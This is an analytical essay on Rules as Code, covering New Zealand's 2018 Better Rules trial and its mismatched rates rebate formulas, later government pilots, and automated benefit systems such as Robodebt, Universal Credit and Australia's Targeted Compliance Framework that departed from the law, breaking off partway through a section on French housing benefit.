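Rules as Code depends on a government's authority to choose one reading of a rule and publish it, an authority that a panel of language models lacks. In 2018, New Zealand officials ran the trial that popularised the idea, and officials in Canada, Britain and Australia have run trials of their own.

### Three weeks in New Zealand

In late January 2018, the New Zealand government's Service Innovation Lab brought nine people together for three weeks. Inland Revenue, the tax agency, sent three business rules specialists, a service designer and a legislative drafter. The business ministry sent a policy analyst and a strategic adviser, the office that drafts the country's legislation sent a drafter, and a software company lent a developer.

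The Service Innovation Lab wanted to know whether people could draft a statute and its code at the same time. *Better Rules for Government Discovery Report* (2018) describes the usual process, in which policy analysts and drafters write the legislation, rules analysts and lawyers restate it, and developers turn the restatement into code. Each group translates the previous group's work without having taken part in it. The team proposed that everyone start from the same diagrams instead. One diagram shows the concepts in a law and how they relate, and another breaks the final question (how much is this person entitled to?) into smaller questions. From the diagrams the team would write the statutory text, a version in structured English called pseudocode, and the software.

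The team tried this on two existing Acts known to cause trouble. One of them, the Rates Rebate Act 1973, reduces rates (local property taxes) by up to $620 a year for low-income homeowners. The team found that the Act merges the test for eligibility with the calculation, so every ratepayer is eligible but most are entitled to nothing. It then published its draft text, pseudocode and Python code side by side.

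The team believed that writing the three versions together had eliminated translation errors, but the versions in the published samples still differ. The draft text says a person is eligible "if" three conditions hold, the pseudocode says she is eligible "only if" they hold, and the code treats them as both necessary and sufficient, which settles the ambiguity that Layman Allen found in statutes in the 1950s. The decision diagram counts relatives by adoption or civil union as possible dependants, while the pseudocode counts only relatives by blood or marriage.

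The formulas differ much more. In simplified notation:

```
Draft text
    income - 15,000 / dependants x 10% x rates paid

Code
    (income - 15,000) / (dependants x 10% x rates paid)
```

Suppose a homeowner pays $2,000 in rates. If we apply the ordinary order of operations to the text, the two versions give these subsidies:

| Income and dependants | Draft text | Code |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000, two dependants | −$1,475,000 | $25 |
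| $35,000, two dependants | −$1,465,000 | $50 |
| $25,000, one dependant | −$2,975,000 | $50 |
| $25,000, no dependants | No answer | $50 |

The code pays more to people with higher incomes and less to people with more dependants, although the scheme exists to help people who can't afford their rates. These mismatches appeared in a report about how to prevent such mismatches. The team had warned that it was using a simplified calculation as a proof of concept, so no homeowner lost money.

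The last row matters most for who holds power. The draft text gives no result for a homeowner without dependants, because it would require dividing by zero. The developer prevented the crash by treating zero dependants as one, with the comment "don't divide by 0". A homeowner who lives alone therefore gets the same subsidy as one with a child. Through what looks like a routine technical fix, the developer made a decision about who gets public money.

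The other statute was the Holidays Act, which guarantees employees four weeks of paid leave a year. The meaning of "week" becomes unclear when someone works irregular hours. If a nurse works four shifts one week and two the next, and takes the four-shift week off, it is not obvious how much of her leave she has used. The team redesigned the entitlement, and the rules it published track leave partly through accumulated hours. It did not publish its draft text and code because they rested on a "speculative reshaping" of the Act that was outside its brief. The new rules still did not settle how to treat employees whose work patterns are unpredictable.

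If a word in a rule is hard to encode, it is reasonable to redesign the rule, provided a legislature then votes on the new one. An official who had to encode the existing Act could not redesign it.

The Service Innovation Lab concluded that rules are hard to encode unless the policy is designed with encoding in mind. It thought code would be most useful for calculations, factual eligibility tests, and often-repeated procedures. It saw no point in encoding provisions that take effect only once, such as those that set up a public body. It advised drafters to put uncertain conditions as late as possible in a chain of decisions, so that doubt about one condition does not hold up the clear ones. It left for later research whether different people following the same process would reach similar outcomes. Three weeks with one team could not answer that, and later experiments with Australian and Bangladeshi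 coders suggest that the answer depends heavily on how closely the teams work together.

In a separate project, the lab encoded about 18 benefits and tax credits for people having a child. For many of them, 80 to 90 percent of the rules seemed to come straight from legislation. The rest appeared on agency websites but not explicitly in the Acts, so the lab inferred that they were agency policy and encoded what it could. It also had trouble with the word "single", because the welfare ministry's test was based on financial, emotional and physical support and left it unclear whether people who were dating counted as single. The resulting calculator went live in March 2018 and combines legislation with what the lab took to be agency policy.

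According to the OECD's *Better Rules, Better Outcomes*, the lab also built a calculator for the rates rebate. The business ministry drew on the trial when it reviewed the Holidays Act, and some of the findings reached a Cabinet paper. Progress was slower elsewhere. Practitioners had started without senior backing and then had to persuade senior officials, and the project's leaders worried that policy staff and drafters might see the work as eroding their professions. The OECD page describes the two calculators as proof of the method's value but does not report how many people used them or how often they gave wrong answers.

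### The OECD's case for official code

Mohun and Roberts (2020) made the fullest case for copying New Zealand in *Cracking the Code*, an OECD working paper. They argue that vague rules become precise anyway once a computer has to apply them. Each agency and company now does this work privately, often long after the legislature has voted. Governments could do it once, in public, while they are still drafting. A drafter who also had to write code would have to decide where she wanted officials to use judgment, and say so. Ministers could test a draft on sample cases before adopting it, and software that relied on a rule could pick up changes to it directly.

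Mohun and Roberts accept most of the thesis that encoding is interpretation, and write that "rules are a manifestation of power, and so is their interpretation and application". They argue that someone will hold the encoder's power whatever governments do, so a public body should hold it openly.

The argument is strongest for rules that agencies already automate. It is weaker for a term such as "good character" in nationality law, because an official can decide one application without writing a precise rule. Mohun and Roberts partly concede this, saying that some laws, such as those against hate speech, work better with less detail because their application has to respond to particular cases and develop over time. They would start with prescriptive rules that many people use.

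They also conceded that, as of 2020, they knew of no government using the approach on a large scale. They could not say what legal status official code should have, how governments would find and correct errors in it, or whether a government would be liable to a company that followed faulty code. They imagined that the approach could fail if enthusiastic teams succeeded with the easiest rules, other agencies copied them with harder ones, and courts rejected some of the encoded readings. In this scenario, the early successes would be a poor guide because they reflect "only the most favourable use cases".

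### Canada, Britain, New South Wales and Denmark

Canadian officials ran an eight-week trial in early 2020 on the rules for vacation pay in federal labour law, which they chose because the rules were narrow and prescriptive. A mixed team turned the rules into a series of yes-or-no questions and then into a prototype. The team noticed that the regulations did not cover how medical leave affects vacation pay, which employers need to know. Scott McNaughton, who led the project, recalled that one of the drafters took him aside to remark on how simple the regulations had looked.

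McNaughton's team worked in public, so Jason Morris, who created the rule-encoding tool Blawx, could follow along and encode the same regulations with different software. Mohun and Roberts take the two encodings as a sign that several technical approaches deserve testing. They don't report whether the two programs gave the same answers, which would have been more useful to know.

In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England wanted to encode the instructions for what financial firms must report to regulators. Their six-month pilot produced a working prototype for two checks, one on the size of loans relative to borrowers' incomes and one on banks' capital. But the team found it "very difficult" to write the rules in a general-purpose programming language and warned that human translation would be expensive at scale. A market survey in 2019 found no existing product that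 met all the team's requirements. Ratios like these are among the most numerical rules in regulation, so vague wording can't explain all of the difficulty.

The Australian state of New South Wales started a programme in 2018 that let each agency encode its own rules. The programme team split the state's code into modules for different laws and built a tool that generates web forms from them. The forms take their questions from the code, so whoever writes a module also decides what every agency that uses it will ask the public, and claimants can't mention facts that the form has no question about.

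Denmark instead changed how ministries write laws. Since 2018, the Danish Agency for Digitalisation has checked bills against seven principles, including simple and clear rules and the possibility of automated processing. It asks drafters whether they have considered using objective criteria. By 2020 the agency's secretariat had responded to 150 legislative proposals.

To make the test objective, a drafter following such advice could change the invented benefit to pay a supplement for a child "registered at the claimant's address" instead of one "living with" the claimant. Computers could then decide every case, and two separated parents could no longer both receive the money. But a mother whose child moved in with her last month would get nothing until somebody updated the register. The legislature would be making this choice in public, which answers Citron's complaint that programmers make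 policy without authority. But it would be choosing the rule partly because a machine can apply it, and people whose lives don't match the register would lose out.

Some governments are well past the trial stage. The Dutch tax authority runs tax calculations from rules written in RegelSpraak, a restricted form of Dutch in which every rule gives a result and the conditions for it. Diver explains in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies* that officials use RegelSpraak to put each year's budget changes into effect and to power the authority's website. Tax rates suit this approach because they change every year and leave little room for argument. French work with the programming language Catala uses similar rules.

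### When the official code and the text disagree

The New Zealand team wanted the text and the code to have "equivalent reliance", which works as long as the two agree. For the homeowner without dependants, the text gave no answer and the code returned $50. The team did not say which should prevail.

Researchers at La Trobe University in Melbourne raised this problem in August 2020, when they commented on a draft of the OECD paper. In the collection by Barnes, Casanovas and colleagues (2020), in *Comments on Cracking The Code*, the legal scholar Jeffrey Barnes writes that the likely success of Rules as Code depends partly on the status of the code. He considers three possibilities:

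| Status of the code | If code and text disagree | Barnes's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Binding law | The code would decide | In Australia, a law that stopped courts from judging the matter themselves would be unconstitutional |
| Official aid to interpretation, like a worked example printed in an Act | The text decides, though a court may use the code to help read it | Lay members of Parliament must have been able to follow the code when they voted |
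| Administrative support | The text decides | Calling the code "official" would mislead people |

Barnes adds that courts would regard code written after an Act had passed as self-serving, and would not use it to interpret the Act. On that view, courts would not use the code from most of the trials, which encoded existing law. The OECD's 2026 consultation proposes encodings that are official but have no effect on how the law is interpreted, which is close to the combination Barnes thought misleading.

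His three categories determine what a court should do, but they matter less to a claimant who never goes to court, because in all three the agency will pay her whatever the program calculates.

Louis de Koker, another of the La Trobe researchers, uses an Australian tax case to show how an agency may treat its own automated output. In December 2014 the Australian Taxation Office wrote to a taxpayer, Mr Pintarich, agreeing to accept A$839,115.43, including estimated interest, if he paid by 30 January 2015. He paid on time, but the office then demanded about A$335,000 more in interest. An official had typed some details into a template for bulk letters and sent the result without reading it. A majority of the Federal Court accepted that the natural reading of the letter favoured Pintarich, but held that the office had never decided to waive the interest because no official had reached that conclusion.

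De Koker asks what an agency would do if it found that an error in an official encoding had cost the government money. An agency that could disown the letter might also try to disown the code. He wants agencies to accept responsibility for such errors in advance and, before they decide which rules to encode, to publish an assessment of the risks and the cost of correcting mistakes. Mohun and Roberts also think that whoever publishes the code should vouch for it.

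The New Zealand researchers whose work the New Zealand Law Foundation summarised opposed binding code, but they wanted the government to redraft the Resource Management Act with the Better Rules method so that computers could process as many applications for resource consents as possible. They objected to a bill for a compulsory internet filter because it let agencies decide how the "electronic system" would work before anyone had written the procedures for review and appeal.

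They also pointed out that some New Zealand statutes already let agencies use automated systems to make decisions. They thought Parliament should give more guidance on how to judge whether such a system is reasonably reliable, including whether it interprets the law reliably. The rates rebate code would be reliable in the sense an engineer might use, meaning that it never crashes and always returns the same answer for the same inputs.

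### The charge of legalism

Diver writes for COHUBICOL, a research project on how computation affects the protection that law gives people. The chapter contrasts legality, under which citizens have some part in making rules and can argue about what they should mean in a particular case, with legalism, under which a rule is a command and citizens' only role is to comply. Diver thinks the vocabulary of Rules as Code, in which people are "rule-takers" or consumers of rules, leans towards legalism.

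The criticism applies more strongly to some uses of code than to others. Diver welcomes software that helps drafters find a cross-reference to a missing section or a condition that nobody could ever satisfy, since the product is still a text that people can dispute as before. The danger grows when code gives advice or carries out decisions, because people may treat its output as the law itself and may have no practical way to argue with it. Diver fears a two-tier system in which people with money consult lawyers and everyone else relies on software.

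Diver points out that if a person handles the difficult cases, as supporters often promise, the people who write the code decide both what the rule means and when somebody may escape from it. They can provide for human review only in the cases they have thought of. In the New Zealand example, nobody would refer the homeowner without dependants to an official, because the code no longer flags her case as a problem.

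Diver also doubts that a small trial shows much about the wider law. The Holidays Act team looked only at annual leave, to keep the problem manageable. A court reading the same section may also need to consider other statutes, past judgments and constitutional principles. Those sources keep changing after the code is finished, and code that nobody updates will go on applying the old law.

Mohun and Roberts had already answered a similar critic, McIntyre, who feared that the programmer's values would replace those of the judges. They replied that they did not want to replace judges. They argued that agencies and companies already apply the law through private code that outsiders cannot inspect, and that published code would at least be open to audit. The advocate gauntlet173 similarly argues that an encoding only has to do as well as the officials who apply the rule now.

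This is a good answer to anyone who would prefer to leave things as they are, and Diver concedes that ordinary legal texts are often obscure and expensive to understand. It is less convincing on the effects of a single official version. If ten payroll companies encode the holiday rules separately, some will make mistakes, but their programs will disagree, and an employee who changes jobs may notice. If all ten use the government's code, they will agree even where it is wrong. A government could still catch some of these errors by comparing its code with independent encodings, as Vernie and Grabmair did with language models, and sending the conflicts to a lawyer.

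### What a pilot can establish

The trials give reasonable evidence that trying to encode a rule exposes gaps in it, which is useful even if nobody runs the code. The Canadian team found that a provision on medical leave was missing, and the New Zealand team identified why the word "week" causes problems.

It is harder to tell whether the coding produced these results, because the trials also brought drafters, developers and service staff into one room for weeks, which was new to many of them. The Service Innovation Lab itself noted that agencies could adopt the method without special technology. A fair test would have a second mixed group spend the same number of weeks looking for gaps in the same statute without writing code.

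The trials also suggest that some prescriptive rules encode well, and the Dutch tax system is stronger evidence because it encodes such rules every year. But organisers who choose a narrow, prescriptive regulation learn little about the rest of the statute book. New Zealand deserves some credit for choosing a notoriously awkward Act, though it did not publish the code for that Act. A government could avoid this selection problem by drawing a few bills at random from those due before its legislature and publishing every result, including any bills the team had to abandon.

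Pilots provide the least evidence on whether the encoded reading is legally correct. They usually last weeks, while a dispute over a statute can take years to reach a judge, and nobody has a reason to sue over a prototype that makes no actual decisions. Even a calculator in public use may go unchallenged for a long time, because people wrongly told they are ineligible may not apply. A lack of court defeats is therefore weak evidence that the code is correct.

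Agencies can test new code without waiting for a lawsuit, because they already hold files on claims that tribunals and courts have decided, including claims the agency lost. A trial could run the code on those files and report how often it repeats a reading that a judge has rejected. Graus counted wrong outcomes in a similar way, but measured them against the Dutch government's own version. Judgments would be a better standard, but only for litigated provisions.

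## Benefit systems whose code departed from the statute

Pilots seldom decide real claims, but benefit agencies have run large automated systems for years, and courts and public inquiries have examined some of them in detail. Their findings from Australia and Britain show four ways a working system can depart from the law. Officials may choose an unlawful method, which programmers then code as instructed. An agency may refuse to make an exception that the law requires, arguing that its system can't easily handle one. It may fail to update its code after the legislature changes the statute. And programmers may code a rule incorrectly.

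### Robodebt's average fortnight

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme the Australian government began in 2015 to recover welfare overpayments. Australian law sets unemployment benefit by the fortnight, so the wages a person earns in one fortnight reduce her payment for that fortnight. The scheme instead took her income from tax office records, averaged it over the fortnights the records covered, and treated the average as her earnings in each fortnight on benefit.

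Suppose, in simplified figures, that the benefit is $550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. A woman has no work for the first half of the year and claims for 13 fortnights. She then takes a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. She received $7,150 in benefit, all of it correctly. Averaging produces this:

```
Income in the tax record                     $26,000
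Average per fortnight     26,000 / 26         $1,000
Benefit at that income    550 - 0.5 x 900       $100
Claimed overpayment       13 x (550 - 100)    $5,850
```

She owes nothing, but the calculation moves half of her later wages into the fortnights when she was out of work. Four other people, each on benefit for the whole year, would fare as follows:

| Earnings, and what the person reported | Real debt | Debt by averaging |
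|---|---|---|
| $2,000 in alternate fortnights, reported accurately | $0 | $4,550 |
| $1,000 every fortnight, reported accurately | $0 | $0 |
| $1,000 every fortnight, reported nothing | $11,700 | $11,700 |
| $200 in alternate fortnights, reported nothing | $650 | $0 |

Averaging works for people with steady earnings, but many people claim unemployment benefit because their work is irregular. Averaging also misses the real debt in the last row. An agency could reasonably use a yearly total to decide whom to ask about their wages, but the total can't show what anyone earned in a given fortnight. The public inquiry wrote that the scheme had traumatised people "on the off-chance they might owe money", in a passage reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

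That inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), made 57 recommendations. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, the inquiry found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income calculation provisions of the Social Security Act. The problem was clear without a subtle reading of the Act. According to Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the report shows that the scheme was known to conflict with social security law from its inception. The programmers appear to have built what officials asked for, so the code would have passed a test against its instructions.

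The Australian government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims above 500,000, presumably because it counts them differently. It also accuses the previous government's ministers of ignoring repeated warnings from victims, public servants, community organisations and lawyers. This is a political opponent's account, but the scheme ended only after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019.

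In 2020 the government reduced every debt that relied on averaging to zero, and the prime minister apologised. It settled a class action by agreeing to repay $751 million and add $112 million in interest, as The Conversation reports. After the royal commission published its findings, the claimants' lawyers appealed against that settlement in September 2024. The new applicants argued, in light of further evidence, that it had not been fair and reasonable, according to Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025). Under the replacement deal the government pays $548.5 million, of which $475 million is compensation. The Federal Court approved the deal on 23 June 2026, almost eleven years after the scheme began, as Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records. Repayment, interest and compensation together come to about $1.34 billion.

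### Two wages in one month

Universal Credit is the British benefit for people who are out of work or on low pay. Each claimant's monthly assessment period starts on the day of the month on which she first claimed. Under regulation 54 of the Universal Credit Regulations 2013, the calculation of her earned income is "to be based on the actual amounts received in that period". Claimants who have children, or whose health limits their capability for work, may earn a set sum each month, the work allowance, before their benefit starts to fall. In 2018 the allowance was £192 for those who also received help with housing costs. Above it, they lost 63 pence of benefit for each pound earned.

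Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady, earned £472 a month, and her employer paid her on the last working day. She had claimed on 31 August 2017, so each of her assessment periods ran from the last day of one month to the second-last day of the next. Whenever the month ended on a weekend, her wages arrived a day or two early. Two wages then fell into one period and none into the next. In 2018 figures, her benefit fell by these amounts:

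| Wages counted | First period | Second period | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in each period | £176.40 | £176.40 | £352.80 |
| Two, then none | £473.76 | £0 | £473.76 |

She earned the same amount in both rows. In the second row she used one work allowance instead of two, because she had no wages in the second period to set the other against. That cost her £120.96. It would have happened four times in 2018, for a loss of about £484. She told the court that she was losing about £500 a year.

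The monthly swings in benefit also caused harm. Her benefit was about £480 for a period with two wages, about £750 with one, and over £900 with none. Another claimant, Erin Barrett, fell about £1,800 behind on her rent. A third, Claire Woods, gave up her intended career path for jobs with a more convenient payday. Woods's sister, who had happened to claim in the middle of a month, did not have this problem.

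Johnson and Woods took the government to court in April 2018, and Barrett and a fourth mother, Katie Stewart, joined Woods's claim in July and August. The judges disagreed about what regulation 54 meant. The lower court held in January 2019 that the department had misread it. On its reading, income only had to be "based on" the amounts received, so officials could adjust the figure when a wage plainly belonged to another month, and the code was therefore wrong.

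The Court of Appeal rejected that reading, "with some reluctance", in *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020). Lady Justice Rose, who gave the main judgment, pointed out that the regulation also covers tradesmen paid in advance and salespeople paid commission for six months' work. If officials had to decide which month each payment belonged to, a computer could no longer calculate the award. She thought it legitimate to consider, when interpreting the regulation, that the government had designed it for automatic calculation. The need for automation therefore influenced the court's interpretation, under which the code was correct.

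The department still lost. Its barrister accepted that the effect on the four women was arbitrary and that no policy required it. Rose held that no reasonable minister would have left the regulations without an exception for them. The department's main defence was the cost of changing the system, on which it had already spent £1.3 billion and needed to spend about £1 billion more. One official estimated that a new calculator would add many hundreds of millions of pounds, while another put the minimum at about £7.35 million, not counting the cost of delay. Staff could correct a case by hand in an hour and a half, but the correction would last only until the claimant changed jobs. The problem may have affected 85,000 claimants, so correcting each case once would have taken about 127,500 hours.

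Rose wasn't persuaded. Weekends and bank holidays are predictable, she reasoned, so a program could detect when a claimant's payday coincided with the end of their assessment period and move the second wage. She added that the department had already amended the regulations many times without "fatally upsetting the computer". Meers's commentary on the case, *Fatally upsetting the computer*, takes its title from that remark. The department's own papers also weakened its argument, because they showed that officials had considered flagging the same pattern when it might cost the government money. In 2012 they had told the minister, who worried that claimants might manipulate their pay, that they were working on thresholds to catch sudden changes in earnings.

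Employers could have prevented some of the trouble by following the tax authority's guidance, which told those who paid early to report the contractual payday instead of the actual payment date. A claimant whose contract named the last day of the month would then have had one wage in every period.

This case is the weakest example here of code that broke a rule, because the program agreed with the regulations. The same department wrote the regulations and commissioned the program, and it acted unlawfully by refusing to write an exception. Its main reason for refusing was the program's supposed rigidity, and claimants lost an allowance that, in Rose's view, the regulations were clearly meant to give them.

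Three days after the judgment, a minister told the House of Commons that the government would not appeal (UK Parliament, *Universal Credit*, 2020). On 20 October 2020, two and a half years after Johnson and Woods went to court, the department laid regulations that let it move a wage into another assessment period (UK Parliament, *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*). Asked in December whether people would get back what they had already lost, a minister told Parliament how the department would treat wages "in future".

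Claimants who wanted money for earlier periods had to challenge the department to get it. In *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2023), an Upper Tribunal judge set aside four decisions about one claimant's benefit as unlawful, two made before the Court of Appeal's ruling and two after, and told the department to decide them again.

### When "must" became "may"

Australian job seekers must complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments to receive benefits. Since 2018 the Targeted Compliance Framework has penalised those who don't. A person who misses enough of these obligations, and whom an interviewer judges capable of meeting them, enters the Penalty Zone. The first failure there costs a week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. After the third, the payment stops, and the person must wait four weeks and apply again.

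The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations sets the policy, and Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decides whether a person had a reasonable excuse for each failure. Under section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, if there was no excuse, the decision-maker "must" impose the penalty. On 8 April 2022 an amending Act changed that word to "may". In simplified form, the system should have changed like this:

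```
Until April 2022
    if the failures are persistent and there is no reasonable excuse
        cancel the payment

From April 2022
    if the failures are persistent and there is no reasonable excuse
        ask an official whether to cancel the payment
```

The government's explanatory memorandum had described a job seeker who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day. Under the new wording, an official could decide that she should keep her money. But the system did not change, and it still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that somebody had no excuse, so no one considered whether cancellation was a suitable response.

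The error continued for so long partly because each group of officials relied on another. *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against Australia's federal agencies, reports that the department's policy team assumed its lawyers knew the system cancelled payments automatically. The lawyers assumed the policy team understood what the amendment did. In April 2021, Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and described a meeting on its questions as "critically important". The department replied that it intended only to support existing practice, and Services Australia raised no further concerns.

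The department interpreted the amendment according to the purpose it had in mind and overlooked the words Parliament had enacted. Fuller thought purpose should guide the reading of rules, but he would be unlikely to have endorsed this interpretation, because the memorandum also referred to flexibility.

The mistake affected 985 decisions about 964 people. Outside lawyers noticed it in September 2023 while advising the department on something else. The department received draft legal advice in March 2024 but did not stop the cancellations until 4 July, almost ten months after the lawyers' warning. It made no public announcement at the time and did not brief the Ombudsman's office until late November. The Ombudsman concluded that the department had left job seekers to bear the risk while it decided what to do.

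The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that First Nations people made up 46 percent of those affected, compared with an average of 16 percent of people using the employment service. It also examines the repayments. By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received $872,963.80, or about $1,445 each. That is roughly the four weeks of benefit a person loses directly when a payment is cancelled, so it leaves little to cover late rent or other resulting losses.

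Compensation is difficult here because, although every cancellation was unlawful, an official who had used the new discretion might still have cancelled some of the payments. Nobody considered this at the time, so it is now impossible to know which ones. This problem didn't arise with Robodebt, where a debt that a person did not owe could be cancelled. The department recommended immediate compensation in 651 cases. The Ombudsman judged its approach unfair because it made people hunt for old records to support further claims when the agencies had made the mistake.

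The same amending Act required the head of the department to issue a set of digital protections covering matters such as natural justice and transparency. More than four years later, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations still has only a draft, on which it consulted the public in September 2026. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan, the department's current head, expects cancellations under section 42AF(2) to resume in early 2027, with people involved in the key decisions. The department has also been inviting people in batches to claim compensation since October 2026.

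### Miscounted days and wrong exits

The Ombudsman's first report also lists five technical errors in the same system, most of which concern when something starts or ends. These are the clearest examples of rules that programmers got wrong.

The department identified the last of these errors in September 2024. A person whose payment is suspended has four weeks to get back in touch after the agency notifies her that she must do so. The program instead counted the 28 days from an earlier notice that told her of her failure. If the first notice came on 1 March and the second on 3 March, the program would cancel her payment after 29 March, although she legally had until 31 March to get in touch.

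The earlier errors were of a similar kind:

- The first kept people in the Penalty Zone too long. It dated from the start of the framework in July 2018, and the department's IT staff found it in April 2020.
- The second had the same effect and followed a policy change in December 2020. Together the first two affected 1,165 people.
- The third came from the repairs to the first two. When officials withdrew a demerit, the system failed to release the person from the Penalty Zone, which produced 99 wrong penalties for 73 people.
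- The fourth moved 88 people into the Penalty Zone before anyone had finished assessing whether they could meet their obligations. It had been there since July 2018, and the department found it in May 2024.

Ninety-nine penalties is a small number, but the third error shows why repairing such a system is risky. Whether a person is in the Penalty Zone depends on their whole history of demerits, so changing one rule can alter the effect of others. The consulting firm Deloitte reviewed the system in 2025 and found that it had become increasingly unstable and that its logic did not match the policy or the legislation. Deloitte could give no assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions.

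After the department had decided to stop the cancellations, the system cancelled another 45 people's payments under a neighbouring section, 42AM, which governs the four-week limit. The total number of people affected by faults under that section is unsettled. In March 2025 the campaign group ACOSS said newly disclosed failures across the framework had affected more than 10,000 people. The Ombudsman cites a newspaper report of an analysis according to which the agency had illegally cancelled more than 300,000 people's payments, but he makes no such finding himself. The department stopped these cancellations in September 2024 and resumed them on 26 October 2026.

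### Who noticed, and how long it took

| Departure from the law | Who exposed it | How long it ran |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt averaging | Recipients, their lawyers and a court | 4 years 4 months |
| Two wages in one period | Four claimants and two courts | At least 3 years |
| Automatic cancellation after "may" | Outside lawyers | 2 years 3 months |
| Early entry to the Penalty Zone | The department's own staff | Almost 6 years |

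The third row runs from when the law changed to when the department stopped cancelling payments. The second runs from Johnson's claim in August 2017 to the new regulations, although the rule predates the claim.

The department's staff found the technical errors, but it took outsiders to expose the others, likely because of what the tests compared. The department told the Ombudsman that its software tests checked whether the code matched the "business rules", the agency's own written instructions for the system. Such a test can catch a program that releases people from the Penalty Zone on the wrong day, but not an instruction to average a year's income, or one that was lawful until the Act changed. The Ombudsman could not be satisfied that anyone tested the system against the law. Services Australia had a quality check for decisions without a legal basis, but its staff believed the automatic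 cancellations were lawful, so the check was unlikely to find them.

The fourth error, however, went undetected through almost six years of internal checks, and perhaps few of the 88 people could have known that the system had moved them too soon. A letter demanding $5,850 gives someone a strong reason to consult a lawyer, but a person who stays in the Penalty Zone a little longer than she should may never find out.

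Stopping an error is also much quicker than repairing its effects. The Australian department took almost ten months to stop the cancellations after the lawyers' warning, and was still inviting people to apply for compensation more than two years after that. In Britain, the new regulations covered later wages, but JN had to appeal to the Upper Tribunal over decisions from 2020. A software change can correct every future payment at once, but correcting past payments depends on records and on whether the agency looks for the people it underpaid.

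Robodebt's victims got the most money back. They were also the largest group, and they had a class action and a royal commission. The commission argued that "removing the human element" from the scheme at the start was a key factor in the harm. In the later cancellations, however, an official did consider each person's excuse, but the system then imposed the penalty without anyone considering the question that the law had added. Human involvement therefore helps only if the person involved makes the decision the statute requires.

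### What open texture explains, and what the cases leave out

Open texture explains very little of these departures from the statute. The meaning of "fortnight" was clear when officials decided to average a year's income, and so was the change from "must" to "may". The 28 days had a definite starting point. The new discretion did involve a vague test, whether cancelling a payment is an appropriate response to someone's failure, but the system never applied that test.

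Universal Credit comes closest to a real dispute about meaning, since two courts took opposite views of "based on". The doubt was about how to read the phrase in context and didn't come from unforeseen facts. The department knew that most British workers are paid monthly and chose a monthly assessment period for that reason. Its papers show no sign that anyone told the minister what happens when payday falls on a Sunday.

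These cases support only part of the thesis that encoding a statute means interpreting it and gives encoders power. They show that whoever controls the code controls what people receive, sometimes for years, even when a court would reject the result at once. They offer much less support for the idea that this power comes from interpreting unclear words. Better drafting of the statute would not have helped the people who received robodebt letters. Citron worried about programmers changing policy unintentionally, but programmers were usually not in charge. In three of the four kinds of failure, either officials made the decisive mistake or no one in particular did.

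That conclusion may partly reflect how such cases come to light. Lawyers can win more easily against a clear breach than against a debatable reading, so judgments and inquiries will tend to contain clear breaches. A programmer's choice between two defensible readings could affect just as many people without ever reaching a judge. Errors that overpay people should also be scarce in this record, because recipients have little reason to complain. All the examples come from two countries with active courts and public inquiries, and the lack of examples from elsewhere could reflect better software or weaker scrutiny.

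The record also has no denominator. Nobody has counted how many benefit systems apply their statutes correctly, so four famous failures can't tell us how often encodings go wrong. Even within one system the rate depends heavily on what one counts:

- Every one of the 985 cancellations under section 42AF(2) between April 2022 and July 2024 was unlawful, a failure rate of 100 percent.
- The 964 people affected were equivalent to about one in 725 of the job seekers on the employment service's books in May 2025.
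- The 85,000 Universal Credit claimants would be about 2.6 percent of the working households that the government expected to be on the benefit, if each came from a different household.

The first figure is the right one for judging whether the department followed the amended section, and the second for judging how much of the whole system that failure affected. Neither figure can be applied to another agency.

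An agency could produce a better figure by having independent lawyers work out the right result for a random sample of its automated decisions each year, using the statute and each person's file, and publishing how often the system's result differed from theirs. The sample would include overpayments and the small errors that nobody complains about. It would need to be large to test rare rules, since a group of 88 people over almost six years would barely appear in it.

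## Coding choices where the statute is silent

Encoders often have to make choices on which the statute gives no instruction. The British Nationality Act did not name the day on which a child became a citizen, so the Imperial College team chose the date of birth, though another sensible date would not have broken the Act either. The argument that encoders hold power is strongest in such cases, because a claimant who suspects an error has no plain text to cite against the code. In contrast, when an agency breaks the statute by averaging a year's wages, a judge can point to the words it broke.

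### Inside French housing benefit

More than 5.5 million people in France receive housing benefit, at a cost of about €18 billion a year. Reforms since 1945 have left six modes of calculation, four formulas and many special cases. The national family benefits fund (CNAF) calculates most of the payments.

Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022), in *Règles, calcul et politique*, set out to compare the fund's code with the law. The fund had published the code of its main system, which dates from about 1997, but it was in COBOL, an old business language, and relied on extra engineering tools that made it unreadable to outsiders. The fund had not published the code of a newer system, which runs on a commercial Oracle product. So the researchers wrote their own version. They collected 106 pages of legislation and regulations, which a lawyer and a programmer, working side by side for 50 hours, turned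 into 7,000 lines of Catala. Legal research and other programming took another 120 hours. The fund's IT department answered few of their questions, so they interviewed ten officials in the ministries that supervise the fund.

Some of the programmers' choices were visible in the forms that claimants fill in. One form asked for the date on which a child was conceived, which is medical information. Merigoux and colleagues think this is probably because the date makes the calculation easier. Suppose a rule counts an expected child from the fourth month of pregnancy. If the form asked only whether a woman had reached that month, and she hadn't, somebody would have to ask her again later. If she gives the date of conception, the program can work out every later payment without contacting her. This saves the fund some work but reduces her privacy, and programmers can make that trade-off without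 any legislator having considered it.

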